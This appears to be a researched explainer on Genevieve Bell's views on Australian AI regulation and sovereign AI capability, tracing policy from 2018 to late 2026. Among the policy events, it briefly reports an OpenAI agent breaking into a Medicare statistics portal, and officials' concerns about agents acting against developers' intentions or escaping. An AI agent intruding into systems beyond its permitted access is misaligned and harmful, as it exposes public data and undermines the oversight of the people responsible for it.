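# Genevieve Bell on AI regulation and sovereign capability in Australia

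## Who Genevieve Bell is and how Australian AI policy developed

Genevieve Bell is an Australian cultural anthropologist and technologist. She joined the American chip maker Intel in 1998, moved to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra in 2017, and was its Vice-Chancellor, or chief executive, from January 2024 to September 2025. She has spoken and written about how the Australian government should regulate artificial intelligence, and about sovereign capability, meaning a country's ability to build, run, adapt or control a technology it relies on without depending wholly on foreign firms or governments. The government's position on AI changed direction more than once between 2023 and late 2026, so the date of each of her statements matters, as does the office she held at the time.

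### From Intel to the university

Bell studied anthropology at Bryn Mawr College and then at Stanford, where she finished a doctorate in 1998 on the Carlisle Indian Industrial School, a boarding school for Native American children. Intel hired her the same year to help build up social science in its research labs in Oregon. Her job was to study how people in different countries used technology. She started the company's first user experience group in 2005 and became a vice president in 2014 and a senior fellow in 2016. From 2008 to 2010, she also advised the South Australian government as a "Thinker in Residence", doing fieldwork on why people did or didn't take up broadband.

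Bell returned to Australia in 2017 and that October delivered the Boyer Lectures, an annual series on the national broadcaster, about being human and Australian in a digital world. At ANU she became the first director of the 3A Institute (autonomy, agency and assurance), which the university founded with Data61, the data research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. She also joined the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the government on science. In 2021 she set up ANU's School of Cybernetics, which grew out of the institute, and directed the school until December 2023. She became Vice-Chancellor on 1 January 2024 and handed in her resignation on 10 September 2025, after a year of conflict over a restructure.

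Two of her industry ties bear directly on AI policy. She worked at Intel for about 18 years, and she was a non-executive director of the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, from January 2019 until 26 September 2023, the day ANU named her as its next Vice-Chancellor. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also paid for part of the research behind a lecture she gave in 2023 on the history of Australia's Overland Telegraph Line.

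Cybernetics, the field her school teaches, is the study of how systems of people, machines and surroundings steer themselves through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on or off, which changes the next reading. A cybernetician would also consider the person who keeps turning up the dial, the draughty window, and the power bill that makes the same person turn the dial back down. With AI, this approach leads to questions about everything around a model, such as who uses it, who supplies the data and electricity, and who can switch it off. Bell made the case for cybernetics to public servants in her 2021 Garran Oration, a yearly address to the Australian public sector.

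### The 2023 report

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following February Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, wanted a quick account of what it meant. At his request, the National Science and Technology Council commissioned Bell, Burgess and colleagues' *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report* (2023). The academies that produced the report use "Rapid Response" in its title, while the government's website uses "Rapid Research". The report is dated 24 March 2023, and the government released it on 1 June.

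The subject was generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request, and the foundation models underneath it. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, on which developers can build many different applications. A large language model is a foundation model that works with text. Husic asked what opportunities and risks foundation models would bring over the next two, five and ten years, and what other advanced economies had done about them since ChatGPT appeared.

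The four lead authors had a few weeks to answer. The text mentions both GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, and Ernie Bot, which the Chinese company Baidu released on 16 March. According to the summary in the Australian Council of Learned Academies' *Rapid Response Information Report*, the authors thought it "almost impossible" to forecast the coming decade's opportunities accurately, and found the known risks clearer. They expected shorter-term effects on "everything from banking and finance to public services, education and creative industries". Bell was still on the Commonwealth Bank's board when she put her name to the report, though this is not evidence that her directorship shaped what it said about banking or anything else.

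Some biographical notes call Bell the report's lead author, which overstates her role. The official listing has four lead authors, Bell, Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq, and gives no division of the work among them. The Australian Council of Learned Academies convened the project, three of the country's academies (science, humanities, and technological sciences and engineering) contributed, and the draft went through peer review. The report therefore contains positions that Bell signed together with three other professors, and it would be wrong to quote it as her own words. A speech in which she makes the same point alone is much better evidence of her own view.

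A second limit is that the government asked for evidence, and the report is not policy advice. It raises questions about whether Australia has enough computing power, skilled people and suitable regulation, but does not recommend what ministers should do. So if it doesn't call for an AI Act, for example, we learn very little about whether Bell wanted one.

### The mandatory guardrails proposal

On the day it released the report, the government also published a discussion paper and opened a public consultation, which drew more than 500 submissions. This was the start of what it called its safe and responsible AI agenda. When Husic described the process to reporters the following January, he put the science council's work first and the consultation second, so the 2023 report belongs at the start of the policy sequence. It is much harder to show that any later rule came out of it.

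The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* records that January 2024 briefing, which launched the government's interim response to the consultation. Husic said most AI was relatively low risk and wanted a voluntary safety standard for it, along with voluntary labelling of AI-generated material. He promised mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. In Australian policy, "guardrails" means duties on those who develop or deploy AI, such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. (Engineers also use the word for filters on a model's inputs and outputs.) Husic said "the days of self-regulation are gone" and answered the worry that rules would stifle innovation by saying that medicines and airlines had both kept improving under strict regulation.

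The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* was worded more cautiously than the minister's remarks, and in hindsight that wording deserved more attention than it got. The government committed to "consider" mandatory safeguards, either by amending existing laws or through a new framework.

Husic then appointed an expert group to help design the guardrails. FST Media listed all 12 members: Bronwyn Fox, Aurélie Jacquet, Terri Janke, Angus Lang, Simon Lucey, Jeannie Paterson, Ed Santow, Nicolas Suzor, Toby Walsh, Kimberlee Weatherall, Peta Wyeth and Bill Simpson-Young. Neither Bell nor her three co-authors are on the list, so nobody can credit her with the group's advice. I would not read much more into her absence, because the group first met on 2 February 2024, a month after she took over a large university, and Husic had already warned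 that more people would want to join than he could include.

The proposal came in September 2024. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that consultations had shown the current regulatory system to be "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Unlike gene technology and nuclear technology, AI had few rules in Australia aimed at the stage where companies build and release systems. The department wanted both developers and deployers to have duties that applied before a system reached the public.

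There were ten guardrails. Organisations would have to:

- set up an accountability process;
- manage risks;
- protect their systems and govern their data;
- test models and monitor them in use;
- keep a human able to intervene;
- tell people when AI is involved;
- give those affected a way to challenge the outcome;
- share information along the supply chain;
- keep records;
- undergo conformity assessments, which are checks that they comply with the other nine.

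The duties would apply in high-risk settings, which the department proposed to define by principles. The department also asked how the duties should apply to general-purpose models.

The department offered three ways to make this law. Parliament could write the guardrails into existing regimes one at a time, pass framework legislation and amend existing laws to match, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. The department gave the public four weeks to respond (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), until 4 October.

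Everything from the interim response to the close of that consultation happened in Bell's first year as Vice-Chancellor. The 2023 report and the discussion paper came before her term.

### What happened to the guardrails

None of the three options became law. Husic lost the portfolio in May 2025, while Bell was still in office, and Tim Ayres took over. In *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, Henry Fraser (2026), a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, dates the proposal's collapse to that reshuffle. The timing fits, but he says the government gave almost no explanation, so we can only guess at its motive.

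The government formally changed course on 2 December 2025, about twelve weeks after Bell resigned, when it released its National AI Plan. The plan put investment and adoption first and left out the mandatory rules. *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' section of the plan on regulation, left existing agencies to deal with AI harms in their own fields and gave a new AI Safety Institute the job of testing models and advising those agencies.

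Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025) disagreed about this decision. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, defended it, arguing that nobody can define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed an approach that looks for gaps in existing law and fills them, but Joseph Davis of the University of Sydney thought the plan was weakest on risk because it tied any new regulation to technology-neutral law. Chahl's objection is serious. Limiting the duties to high-risk settings, as the 2024 proposal did, reduces the problem, but a judge would still have to decide what counts as AI in those settings. It is harder to answer Fraser's complaint that two and a half years of consultation had found existing laws inadequate, and that the government then chose to rely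 on them without acknowledging the contradiction.

The government kept to its new approach into 2026. In February, Fraser reports, it scrapped a planned AI expert body after spending 15 months and $200,000 convening it. On 1 April it responded to a Senate inquiry into AI that had reported in November 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026) says that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It also says that the AI Safety Institute would get $29.8 million over four years and would "not be a regulator".

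The direction changed again on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese created an Office of AI in his own department and promised legislated Australian Standards for AI. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* is mostly about large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and use water efficiently, and about protecting artists from having their work used for training without their control. In a speech covered by Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, Albanese also warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". A week later, Fraser reviewed the consumer safety priorities that ministers had since added, including a digital duty of care, and found mostly old initiatives that had been waiting for months or years.

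Policy moved further after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, which the company did not tell the government about until September. On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the regulator would enforce legislated standards on every company that develops frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day, and wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks and rapidly report incidents, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The AI Safety Institute would independently assess models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted a recommendation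 to consider new criminal offences, including one for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

The government is again proposing binding rules, but with a different scope. The 2024 guardrails would have covered a firm that used a modest AI tool in a high-risk setting. Husic gave reporters hiring and firing as one example of what worried people. The November measures apply to the few companies that build the most powerful models, so an employer with a biased screening tool would still be subject only to the older laws on discrimination, privacy and work. The government expects to legislate its AI standards in early 2027 and has not yet said how large the penalties will be.

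## What Bell says regulation should cover

Bell's fullest public statement on AI and government is *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sector* (Bell, 2018), a talk she gave on 20 March 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Then director of the 3A Institute, she spoke for about 25 minutes to public servants at the National Gallery of Australia in Canberra. She described five places where she thought AI was already raising questions for government, but she didn't propose a law, and she left the questions for a panel of officials and technology executives to answer.

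### The steam engine and the train

Bell first complained that people used "artificial intelligence" for everything from data and algorithms to autonomous machinery, and seldom defined it. She then made a comparison she used all that year, that AI was "no more and no less than the steam engine". Australians, she said, weren't yet talking about the trains, boats and machinery that the engine would power. According to Newington College (2018), she told an audience at a Sydney school that nobody yet knew what the train would be.

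In this comparison, how the engine is used matters more for regulation than the engine itself. A steam engine that pumps water out of a mine and one that pulls a passenger train may be nearly the same machine, but they endanger different people, and rules about signals and level crossings only make sense for the train. This is a good argument for regulating uses of AI but a weak one against regulating the models themselves, since boilers also exploded and nineteenth-century governments eventually inspected them too.

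Bell did not want officials to wait until a technology was widespread before considering how to regulate it, so her five examples were all things that already existed. She told them about a 2003 photograph of people on a Tokyo railway platform, absorbed in phones that already offered maps, shopping and dating based on location. When her team at Intel said this might be the future, senior leaders put it down to the Japanese being weird.

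### Data and algorithms

Bell used the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to raise four questions about data: who owns it, who can see it, where it sits, and how long it stays useful. She said the Roomba was the most common robot on the planet, with about ten million in people's homes, and that its maker's chief executive had revealed the year before that the machines were also collecting data. They could map a home, and the ones with cameras could identify the furniture. She put the share with cameras at about 30%, but a week later she said about 20%, according to ANZSOG's *Professor Genevieve Bell* (2018), a report of her speech to a conference on government data. Her numbers are better taken as illustration, and the four questions don't depend on them.

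The joke about robots also changed the subject from extinction to vacuum cleaners, and the talk never returned to the possibility that people might lose control of very capable systems. That is now a large omission, because the regulator the government announced in November 2026 is meant for the companies that build such systems.

Bell thought policymakers should keep in mind that data is always about the past and that it is always partial, because an organisation only has the data it collected. In her example, a government that wants to close the gender pay gap takes humans out of pay decisions and trains a model to set pay using all the salaries on record. In those records, she said, women earn 70 to 80 cents for every dollar men earn.

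At the middle of that range, the records show a woman on $75,000 where a man in the same position is on $100,000, and a model that has learned the pattern well will recommend those two salaries. If everyone then gets a 4% rise, he earns $104,000 and she earns $78,000. The ratio is the same, but the gap has grown from $25,000 to $26,000, and the new salaries go into the next round of training data. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the model would do very well if someone tested its accuracy against real salaries.

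Bell's remedy was to build new data sets or change the weight of some records. She saw that this would be awkward for officials who believe in evidence-based policy, because they would be using "counter evidence" to what the records show. She did not say who should choose the new weights, which is the hard part because whoever chooses them is in effect setting pay policy.

Bell defined an algorithm as an automated process in which, if one thing happens, another should follow. People write some algorithms by hand, and machines extract others from patterns in data, but she argued that both kinds contain assumptions. The founder of an American dating site believed that men only liked women shorter than themselves, and he built that belief into the matching algorithm. This came out when a customer who liked taller women sued. Google used machine learning to label photos, and the tool labelled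 African-American faces as gorillas. According to Bell, Google had trained the tool on a tenth of users' uploaded photos and tested it on the other nine tenths. The whole collection had too few Black faces, so the test had the same gap as the training. The staff who checked the results saw faces like their own and didn't notice that others were missing.

Bell said officials would need a way to inspect an algorithm and find out what data it was trained on and who decided which factors to weigh against each other. She raised the same questions about systems that agencies buy from overseas.

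### Trust, supervision and safety

Australia had brought in new rules on data breaches the month before the talk. Bell thought that privacy was only part of the problem, because someone then uses the data to make decisions. She pointed to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had used Facebook data to build models of people. The company needed the data only once. A firm that has built such a model can keep it after losing access to the data or deleting its copy, so a law that makes companies report breaches doesn't address what they have already learned. She also asked what happens when someone combines two data sets into a third that no rule covers.

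Her other point about trust was that citizens are not consumers. Young people who disliked Facebook were leaving it for other platforms, but a person who depends on a welfare payment can't switch to another government. The fact that Facebook gets to do something is therefore not reason enough for an agency to do it too. She went further the following week, saying, according to ANZSOG, that some very large enterprises "no longer require democracy to flourish" and that mixing up the goals of consumerism and citizenship makes it easier to violate trust.

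Bell's fourth example, from that day's news, was a crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car with a person in the driver's seat killed a pedestrian. She said little was known about the crash, but used it to explain a general problem with human supervision. A computer that suddenly needs help requires a response within microseconds, and people take far longer to stop what they're doing and understand the situation. If she is right, a rule requiring human supervision can leave a person present and responsible but with no real chance to act.

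Last, she asked how governments would know whether AI was working. For 200 years people had judged technology by speed and output, and she wanted them to consider other measures, such as the quality of decisions. Her model was a set of German guidelines on driverless cars from the previous summer. In her account, Germany would not consider allowing these cars on its roads until they met a safety standard for pedestrians, as part of a test for the whole community. A car that halved injuries to its passengers but hurt more pedestrians would fail this test, even if it passed one designed for buyers. The equivalent in a welfare office would be to count people wrongly refused a payment as well as the minutes saved per claim.

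Bell took no part in the panel that followed, so its remarks on regulation are not hers, but her question about measures prompted debate. James Kavanagh of Microsoft called metrics a human way of seeing the problem, because a learning system weighs tens of thousands of parameters instead of one number. But he also said that such a system tries to maximise a "utility function", and somebody has to choose that function. An audience member from the Department of Finance made a similar point, using the example of a driverless car that takes the fastest route with a pedestrian in the way.

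The only specific law that came up was the European Union's data protection regulation. Tatham Oddie, who ran the software company Readify, described the rights it gives people to an explanation and to deletion, but doubted that deleting an account meant much when, for many people, Facebook is the internet. Charles McHardie, chief information officer of the Department of Human Services, said that if his department refuses a claim, the officer who made the decision can explain it on appeal, but he didn't know how to get the same explanation from a neural network.

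### The 2023 report on risk and law

The 2023 report, which Bell wrote with three co-authors, has a narrower subject than the 2018 talk but covers law in much more depth. Bell gave no view in the talk on most of what follows.

Bell and her co-authors sorted the risks into three categories: technical, contextual and social, and systemic. A hospital that used a chatbot to draft discharge notes could face all three. The model might invent a dose, which is a technical failure. A tired doctor might sign the notes without reading them, a contextual and social risk that depends on the ward and its staffing. If most hospitals rented the same model from one company, a single fault could affect them all at once, which is a systemic risk. The hospital could find the invented dose by testing the model in a laboratory, but it would learn very little about whether doctors read the notes or about the danger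 of depending on one supplier.

Bell and her co-authors saw several points where governments could intervene in the technology stack, the layers that run from computing power and data through the model to the finished product and its users. A government that only checks models, or only punishes bad uses, leaves the other layers unregulated.

They doubted that soft law was enough. Soft law means principles, standards and codes that are meant to influence conduct but have no legal force, such as Australia's AI Ethics Principles. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported an "overwhelming view" in later submissions to the government's consultation that voluntary compliance with the principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings.

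Bell and her co-authors also saw limits to risk-based rules, which are strict for dangerous uses and light for harmless ones. Such rules work well enough for a spam filter or a tool that ranks job applicants. But a general-purpose model has no single use when its developer releases it, so the regulator must either guess how people will use it or wait to find out. If the regulator waits, the developer may by then be the only one who could fix a problem. Australia also had no general duty to assess the risks of an AI system, so whether a company had to do so depended on the laws that covered its field.

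### How the ten guardrails compare

The guardrails that the government proposed in September 2024 address most of these concerns. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted developers of facial recognition to test its accuracy on different social groups, and such a test would probably have exposed the fault in Google's photo tool. Organisations would have to tell people when AI had informed a decision about them and give them enough information to challenge it, which would partly solve McHardie's problem. They would also have to assess risks before using a high-risk system, so the gap that the 2023 report identified would close for those systems. Developers of general-purpose models would have to attack their own models to look for dangerous capabilities, and tell the government when they trained the largest ones.

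Bell's pay example is harder to address with the guardrails. The department wanted training data to be "fit for purpose and representative", but salary records with a 25% gap are a problem because they are representative. Organisations would also have to identify and mitigate biases in their data, so a careful employer would probably catch the problem. But the department did not explain what to do when data is biased because it accurately reflects the past.

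The department had considered the problem of handing control back to a person, and accepted that involving a human in real time may be impractical and may even make a system less reliable. In those cases, it wanted developers to design the system so that a person could review a decision afterwards and reverse it. Later review can correct a refused payment but can't undo a collision. Carolyn Semmler, a psychologist at the University of Adelaide, raised a related concern with the Science Media Centre in September 2024. She said that a model's performance doesn't predict the risks that appear when people use it to make real decisions, and that there was little evidence about what those risks are.

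The ten guardrails omit some of what Bell raised in 2018. None would require a company to destroy a model built from data it should never have had. The data would have to be legally obtained, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources left enforcement and liability for later. A welfare agency would have the same duties as a shop, although the government was working on its own use of automated decisions in a separate reform. There was also no equivalent of the German standard. Organisations would have to consider harm to "people, community groups and society", and might find a risk so severe that they ought to reconsider the whole use, but the government would not set a level of safety that a system had to reach before it could be used. The guardrails would probably not have applied to the vacuum cleaner, because they covered only high-risk settings and general-purpose models.

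Bell is not known to have commented publicly on the guardrails between 2023 and 2025. She was not among the 26 experts whose reactions the Science Media Centre published when the proposal came out. She also did not sign the submission in which Daniel Angus and twelve other academics told the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that they too thought the current framework was not fit for purpose. She did still talk about AI in public while Vice-Chancellor. In *AI*, an Atlassian podcast episode, she discussed where the term came from and how films had influenced it.

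Two of the academies that had contributed to the 2023 report did respond. Chennupati Jagadish, president of the Australian Academy of Science, called for the "urgent introduction" of the guardrails, and Kylie Walker, who ran the Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, wanted robust measures quickly. ACOLA (2023), the council of the academies, described Bell as a fellow of Walker's academy in its statement on the report's release. But fellows don't have to agree with their academy, so we can't take Walker's comment as Bell's view.

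### Questions instead of rules

In her 2018 talk, Bell did not define the systems a law should cover or suggest a threshold, regulator or penalty. She ended with three sets of questions for the panel. This left very little to draft legislation from, even though one of the people who asked the panel a question worked at the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws. Bell was open about this approach. *Genevieve Bell on our tech future* (Nally, 2018) quotes her telling another government audience that month, "This is not a set of predictions. This is a conversation."

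The best reply comes from an opponent of the guardrails, an American think tank called the Center for Data Innovation. In its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), the Center objected that the government had told organisations to test their systems without deciding what the tests were for. Tests might check for discrimination in criminal justice and for reliability in critical infrastructure. Until the government chooses, the Center argued, organisations may run generic tests that miss the real concern. Shaanan Cohney, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, made a similar complaint to the Science Media Centre, predicting that such high-level rules would lead companies to hire an auditor and tick boxes on a spreadsheet. If they're right, somebody has to answer Bell's question about how to measure success before anyone can write a useful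 rule about testing.

According to Computerworld's *What is it going to feel like when technology is making decisions*, Bell told an accounting software conference later in 2018 that AI was a bit like innovation, in that everyone says it and everyone has a different definition. With so many definitions in use, an official who asks whether "the AI" is safe will get a vague answer, but may get one that a regulator can check by asking which salaries went into the training data and who decided how to weigh them.

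This reply is a better defence of the 2018 talk than of the years that followed. By September 2024 the government had ten draft rules, three legal options and a list of questions for the public. That was the time for Bell to offer answers instead of questions, but she is not known to have done so.

### Risks that do not come from AI

The Center for Data Innovation also argued that rules aimed at AI do not address older, more ordinary failures, citing Robodebt, an automated scheme the Australian government introduced in 2016 to recover welfare payments by matching income data. The scheme sent out more than 700,000 debt notices, of which 470,000 were wrong. Its method, simple enough for a spreadsheet, averaged a person's income over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, so the payments they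 properly received while out of work could look like a debt. A Federal Court judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", and the Center concluded that guardrails for AI might create a false sense of security while leaving poor oversight in place.

This objection is strong against the guardrails but weaker against Bell. Her definition of an algorithm, if this happens then that should happen, covers Robodebt whether or not it was AI. She has also long blamed whole systems, telling Gibb (2023) in an interview that "all of our big problems are really systems problems." Robodebt had almost everything she warned about in 2018: partial data about the past, an assumption built into a formula, and citizens who could not switch to another provider.

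Bell did not mention Robodebt in her talk, and nobody raised it in the discussion. The Department of Human Services was running the scheme that day. Its chief information officer was on the panel, and one of its deputy secretaries chaired the session.

The guardrails can be partly defended. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies failures of this kind at the University of Queensland, told the Science Media Centre that Robodebt was "technically not AI but comparable". He blamed poor data and a lack of human intervention and of any process for people to challenge the result, and he thought the guardrails addressed all of these "very specifically". The Center for Data Innovation's remedies were human oversight, legal checks and clear accountability, similar to what the government had proposed. So the two sides disagree less about the duties than about what should trigger them. Robodebt would have fallen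 under a law covering any automated decision with serious consequences for a person, but might well have fallen outside one covering only AI.

The Center's broader claim that AI is "a tool, not a decision-maker" was a fair description of Robodebt, but it is a poor one of the OpenAI agent that broke into a Medicare portal in June 2026. Better public administration in Canberra would not have stopped a company's agent from trying to break in.

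## Reliance on foreign AI and what Australia could build

In 2017 and 2018, Bell expressed concern that imported AI systems may contain values and assumptions that Australians don't share. In the 2023 report, she and her co-authors also worried that Australia may lack the computers, data and people to make its own.

### What comes inside an imported system

In 2017 Bell talked to the ABC, the national broadcaster, about robots with "Australian values". The phrase is appealing but hard to apply, because Australians disagree about a great deal. A government that wanted such a robot could build one, or buy an American one and specify how it must behave.

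Bell was more precise in her March 2018 talk to public servants, where she distinguished tools an agency builds on its own data from tools it buys from overseas. For the purchased tools, she asked what data the maker had trained them on, and what in the algorithms "may not comport to our values or even our laws". She then asked how officials would regulate or scrutinise them.

Imported AI can conflict with Australian values without breaking Australian law. An employer who relies on an imported hiring tool that marks down older applicants may be breaking Australian discrimination law, and a court can act once somebody proves what the tool did. But an imported tutoring program that teaches American spelling and is written as if every family celebrates Thanksgiving breaks no law. No regulator will take a complaint about it, so the buyer has to check for such problems before signing the contract.

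Agencies were already using foreign technology this way. On the panel after Bell's talk, Charles McHardie described the digital assistants the Department of Human Services had built with products from IBM, Microsoft and Google. One of them, Roxy, answered about 80% of the questions junior claims staff asked it. The department had trained Roxy on questions and answers from Skype sessions between junior and senior officers, so it knew where that data came from, but it would have had far more trouble finding out what the American companies had used to develop the underlying software.

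Tatham Oddie gave the panel a smaller example. When he inserted a photo of a Syrian refugee camp into PowerPoint, its new automatic captioning described a group of people on a beach. He could correct the caption because he had the photo in front of him, but someone whose claim has been turned down usually can't see the information the software used.

### Capacity in March 2023 and since

Bell and her co-authors found in the 2023 report that a few companies, mostly American, controlled generative AI. Australia was strong in computer vision (software that interprets images), robotics and AI governance, but relatively weak in language models. The barriers were shortages of computing power, data and skilled staff. Removing one barrier achieves little while the others remain, because even a brilliant team can't train a large model without thousands of specialised chips, and it will train a bad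 one if it has the chips but too little text.

The report put Australian initiatives at A$100 million, compared with £900 million for a British supercomputer and €3 billion in Germany. At the exchange rates of the time, the foreign sums were worth about A$1.6 billion and A$4.8 billion. The gap is smaller per person, at roughly A$4 in Australia, A$24 in Britain and A$57 in Germany. The comparison is rough because the British figure is for a single machine.

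The report also makes an error about the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not published, and its own footnote contradicts the main text. The argument still holds because it only requires that such models be very expensive to train, but the report is not a reliable source for the model's size.

Much more money has arrived since then, most of it foreign. *Made in Australia*, a 2025 statement by the Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), cites Microsoft's 2023 commitment of A$5 billion to build data centres in Australia and Amazon's later plan to spend A$20 billion expanding its own in Sydney and Melbourne. The academy found that Australia's public supercomputers, though vital for science, were not designed for developing AI models. Start-ups and other small firms also had trouble getting access to them.

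Britain's new government shelved the supercomputer in August 2024 and revived the project the following June. International Business Times' *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (2026) still put Australia behind Britain and Canada on funding and computing power in September 2026.

If anything, the market has become more concentrated. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyberintelligence agency, told a parliamentary inquiry the same month that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were "several leagues ahead" of their competitors, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026).

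### Local models and public data

Bell and her co-authors saw opportunities that didn't require Australia to outspend anyone. One was to adapt existing models, small and large, to Australian needs. Engineers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on examples of the job they want done, such as a few thousand Australian hospital discharge notes with local drug names and abbreviations. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training. If the model is small enough, the hospital can run it on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. But a fine-tuned model retains much of what it learned in its original training, so Bell's question about what was in the foreign data still applies.

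The other opening was public data. The report names Trove, the National Library's free online archive, and the collections of the Bureau of Meteorology and the Bureau of Statistics. Decades of rainfall and temperature readings could help train a forecasting model but would be of little use to a language model, which needs text. Trove's digitised newspapers contain an enormous amount of text, but most date from before 1955, and many come from the decades of the White Australia policy, which restricted non-European immigration. Bell's warning that data is always about the past applies here, because a model that learned Australian values from Trove might well learn those of the early twentieth century.

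ATSE made a similar case for national datasets two years later. Its suggestions included climate models for planning adaptation and AI that serves remote communities and can work with sparse data. Large foreign companies have little commercial reason to build the latter, which is a better argument for public money than a general wish for an Australian chatbot.

The 2023 report also raises the question of who would own the models that hospitals and schools use. Suppose a state rents a tutoring model for five years and its teachers correct the model's mistakes every day. If the contract lets the company keep the corrections, the state has paid to improve a product that it must keep renting, and a rival supplier would have to start without those corrections. A government can deal with this in the contract, but it has to do so before the teachers start work.

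The report also raises First Nations data sovereignty, the principle that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples should control data about their communities, lands and cultures. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the subject, which is mostly about Australia's dependence on Californian technology companies. If a federal agency trained an Australian-owned model on recordings of an Aboriginal language without the speakers' consent, it would add to the nation's sovereign capability but violate the speakers' data sovereignty. ATSE counts Australia's frameworks for governing such data among the country's advantages, but a community gains little from a framework unless it can refuse to let its data be used.

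### Building, hosting and inspecting

"Sovereignty" in this debate can mean building models, hosting them on Australian soil, or being able to inspect and govern them. A country can have any one of these without the others. For example, an Australian company could build a model and refuse to disclose its training data, while a model hosted in Sydney could be run by an American company that makes every decision about it in San Francisco. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, warns that Australia could end up supplying the land, electricity and water while others keep the technology and the control. But a regulator with the right powers could demand training records even from a company with no Australian staff, provided the company wanted to sell in Australia.

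In 2018, Bell assumed that agencies would keep buying some systems from abroad and asked how they would scrutinise them. Her remark about Australian values is compatible with building robots but doesn't require it. The 2023 report gives more support to building, mainly in the modest form of adapting models and using public data. Her own statements support hosting the least. The closest she came was asking in 2018 where data is kept, using a vacuum cleaner as her example.

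She did not use the phrase "sovereign capability" in that talk, and it is unconfirmed whether she used it as Vice-Chancellor in 2024 or 2025. Her earlier questions should not be taken to imply the positions that other people took in the debate from 2024 to 2026.

### Build or buy

ATSE gave the strictest definition of sovereign AI: capability "developed, publicly owned, operated and controlled by Australians". It asked for A$4.5 billion to A$5 billion over five years to pay for five to seven "AI factories", government-funded hubs with computing power and data storage that would be linked to universities and open to researchers, agencies and small companies. Besides security, the academy argued that foreign AI may reflect its home country's values, that farming tools designed for other climates may work badly in Australia, and that foreign companies collect most of their revenue overseas,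 where Australia can't tax it. In September, ATSE (2026) again called for Australian-owned infrastructure, models and datasets.

The academy's request comes to about A$1 billion a year, and the five-year total is at most a quarter of what Amazon alone planned to spend. That is probably enough for good specialised models and a serious research facility, but it isn't enough to compete with OpenAI. The academy's case is more convincing where it doesn't depend on competing.

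Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, thought the country could do without its own foundation models. According to *Scott Farquhar is wrong*, by the consultant Simon Kriss, Farquhar told the National Press Club in July 2025 that Australia had strengths in data centres running on green power, that making chips might be out of reach, and that Australians could use the American, European and Chinese models that were already available.

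"Yes, we can. Until we can't," Kriss replied. He wanted Australian teams to build models under Australian law and fully disclose the training data. He also argued that defence and intelligence agencies would need access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

This reply is only partly right. If a company publishes a model's weights, an agency can download them, test the model as much as it likes and keep running it whatever the company later decides. So "until we can't" applies only to future models. But the weights don't come with a list of what the model was trained on. Kriss is right about this, and Farquhar's approach doesn't address it. Bell raised the same point in 2018.

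Kriss overstated one of his examples when he wrote that President Trump's AI Action Plan proposed to make American models remove all references to climate change and diversity. The plan proposed removing those references from a federal framework for managing AI risk. It also proposed that the US government contract only with developers whose models were free of "ideological bias", so the worry about politics influencing the models had some basis.

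A larger problem for Farquhar's view is that a country can download only the models that companies choose to release. If Bradshaw is right about how far ahead the two American firms are, an agency that needs their strongest models has to use them on those firms' terms.

### The plan to attract frontier training

The government has talked as if it wants to build an AI industry in Australia. In his 2026 *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, Andrew Charlton, then assistant minister for the digital economy, said Australia could build a world-class AI industry or "permanently rent that capability abroad". In July the Prime Minister spoke of "designing it, making it, building the capability right here".

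*Getting it right*, a September 2026 consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, defines sovereign AI capability much more loosely than the academy does. Its definition includes developing AI in Australia, partnering with the leading AI firms and adopting AI across the economy. By that definition, a bank that subscribes to ChatGPT arguably contributes to sovereign capability. An American company that trained its next model in New South Wales would certainly contribute, though it would fail the academy's test.

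Officials explained why they wanted such training at the parliamentary hearing that Information Age covered. Bradshaw said her agency already had the most advanced models available, but that its access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Her main sources of information about AI agents behaving abnormally or escaping were the media and voluntary conversations with companies. Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, said the military couldn't depend on offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off".

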